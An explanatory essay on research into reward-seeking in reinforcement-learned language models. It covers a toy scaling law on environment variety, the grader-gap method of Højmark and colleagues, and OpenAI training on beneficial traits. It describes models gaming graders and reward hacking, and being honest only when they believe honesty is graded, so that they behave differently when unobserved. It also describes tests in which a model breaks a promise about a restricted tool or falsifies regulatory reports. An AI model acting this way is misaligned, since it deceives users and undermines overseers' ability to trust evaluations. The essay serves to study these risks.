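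A contest in autumn 2026 tested how well people could predict the side effects of supervised fine-tuning, though not of reinforcement learning. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports that a research group fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 traits and measured the changes in all 24. Before the group released its data, outsiders submitted either a table of predictions or a written theory, which a language model converted into predictions. Entries were scored by the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 0 meant the predictions carried no information and 0.85 was the highest achievable score.

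The best outside entry, Quine, scored 0.36 or 0.28, depending on whether the 672 changes it left blank counted as predictions of zero. A theory based on human psychology scored 0.30. All 16 entries did better than chance, but none reached half the maximum score. These forecasters knew which trait each model had been trained to show, whereas in reinforcement learning a forecaster would first have to work out which traits the reward reinforces.

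### Why variety may favor reward-seeking

Reward-seeking requires beliefs about what a grader will reward. A language model has read a lot about how developers train AI systems, so it can form such beliefs, unlike a simulated walker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that leads to rewarded behavior without unnecessary reasoning. The same argument applies to a wider family of goals closely tied to being selected by training.

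Environment variety may affect which traits training spreads, because only some skills carry over between environments. A model might learn the quirks of one software library in a programming environment and a refund policy in a customer-service environment, but neither helps with the other task. Predicting what the grader will check can help in both, so every environment may reinforce it.

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 online post, turns this idea into a toy model. In each environment, the expected reward is

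p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill),

where p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward. The two skills are the average rewards with and without such reasoning. At the start p is tiny, but reward-seeking attempts do better, so training increases p. Training also improves the local skill, which narrows the gap between the two. If local skills catch up while p is still small, reward-seeking never becomes common.

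The number of environments can decide this race. Suppose there are N of them, reward-seeking carries over fully from each to the others, and local skills don't carry over at all. While p is small, it then grows at a rate of roughly

N × p² × (skill gap).

One factor of p appears because training can reinforce reward-seeking only when it occurs. The other appears because the same push on a network's internal scores changes a small probability less than a large one. Let p₀ be the initial value of p, and let G be the skill gap added up over training until local skills close it. Reward-seeking takes over if

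N × p₀ × G > 1, approximately.

If G is 5, it takes about 200 environments when one attempt in 1,000 is reward-seeking at first, and about 2,000 when one in 10,000 is.

This boundary is a straight line on a log-log plot. *Physics of RL* also reports a roughly straight line from simulations with up to 10,000 environments, including simulations in which skills carried over better between similar environments than dissimilar ones. The post calls this a toy scaling law.

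The law depends on strong assumptions. Reward-seeking must help on average at the start and carry over at least as well as other skills. The model also divides attempts into just two kinds, adds the effects of different environments linearly, and assumes that training continues until nothing changes. It leaves out the possibility that local knowledge makes reward-seeking more effective, which would favor it further.

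The assumption about carrying over is probably the most doubtful. Arithmetic, careful reading and checking one's work also help in many environments, and they have nothing to do with pleasing a grader. If varied training teaches these skills quickly, the gap closes sooner and reward-seeking has less time to spread. Nobody has yet measured the quantities in the formula for a large model. *Physics of RL* proposes starting with small language models, where researchers can measure or even set these quantities.

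Adding varied environments therefore removes accidental goals, because each one is another chance for a goal such as "go to the end of the level" to stop earning reward. More environments can't expose reward-seeking in the same way, because doing whatever the grader rewards always earns reward during training. Pursuing the intended goal also always earns reward if every grader is accurate. The two goals are rewarded differently only where a grader is wrong, and there the reward goes to the model that follows the grader. A developer who adds hundreds of generated environments, many with faulty checkers, may therefore remove most accidental goals while strengthening reward-seeking.

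### Opposed beliefs about the grader

Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly, because a reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the designer wants. Sometimes a model's written reasoning reveals it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. But models can act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

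Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what a model believed and measured whether its behavior followed. Models may distrust claims in a prompt, so the researchers fine-tuned them on invented news articles, academic papers and textbook passages that treated the claims as facts. One set of documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact Python syntax for repeated operations, and that users prefer ordinary loops.

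A single belief would prove little. A model that starts writing comprehensions might want to please the grader, but it might also assume that users like them, or simply have comprehensions on its mind after reading so much about them. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences swapped. Their measure is

grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the user prefers loops) − (share when the grader prefers loops and the user prefers comprehensions).

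If the first copy writes comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that follows users' preferences over the grader's has a negative gap, and one that writes comprehensions at the same high rate in both copies has a gap of zero.

The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to defer to the user, one to the grader and one to OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps were in favor of the authority it was trained to defer to. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, had a grader gap of 86 points. The unmodified model's gap was 33 points, so the gap can be well above zero even without special training. A reward-hacking version of a second model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less,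 which is consistent with Redwood Research's view that this version had learned the hacking less deeply.

The main experiment used checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues used documents that put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law over three harmless choices of programming style. The model sided with the grader increasingly often from the early to the late checkpoints. When the documents put two of the other authorities in conflict, the model favored neither by much at any checkpoint. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

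The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. One copy of each checkpoint learned to believe that graders reward finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and a second copy learned the reverse. The early checkpoint behaved similarly under both beliefs, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on which belief it had learned. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, gave the same result. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it believes the test rewards honesty, then act differently where it thinks nobody is grading.

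Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers use more reinforcement learning, but their evidence for an increase comes from one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why, but the result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model more reward-seeking.

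Neither experiment varied the number of environments, so neither tests the toy scaling law. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, using the same total compute for each copy, and then measure each copy's grader gap. The environments' checkers would have to be equally accurate, since faulty checkers alone could raise the gap.

### Training on beneficial behavior

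Since unrewarded traits can spread, good ones might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model write difficult conversations in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, which would require a risky software update. A good answer finds a workaround, or updates only a few robots that are charging and can go back to the old software.

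These conversations made up 5 percent of the training data for one model, which Jagadeesh and colleagues compared with a model that received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The first model scored 0.607 on new conversations of the same kind, compared with 0.406 for the second. It also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered topics such as deception, reward hacking and mental health. Its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, it was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3.

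Two further experiments make it unlikely that the model improved only because the training conversations resembled the evaluations. In one, the added conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating at programming and of deception in written reasoning. In the other, the added conversations excluded health and science, and the model still improved on health evaluations. In the Price equation, this means ω changed for prompts unlike any in the added data, which is possible because the same weights produce all of a model's answers.

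The 5 percent of the training mix added both new situations and new grading criteria, so the gains can't be attributed to environment or reward alone. They do show that a small part of the mix can affect behavior far outside its subject. The model was also harder to steer toward harmful behavior with prompts, and it kept more of its good behavior after the researchers fine-tuned it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers.

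Højmark and colleagues' findings suggest another explanation for some of these gains. A model that has learned that graders reward honesty may be honest in evaluations because it recognizes them as evaluations, which would raise its scores on many kinds of tests. This explanation fits the resistance to harmful fine-tuning less well, since unsafe training examples might just teach a reward-seeking model that graders now want unsafe answers. Measuring the grader gap in both of OpenAI's models would help test this explanation. If the extra conversations taught the model to value honesty itself, its honesty should depend less on what it believes the grader wants than the other model's does.
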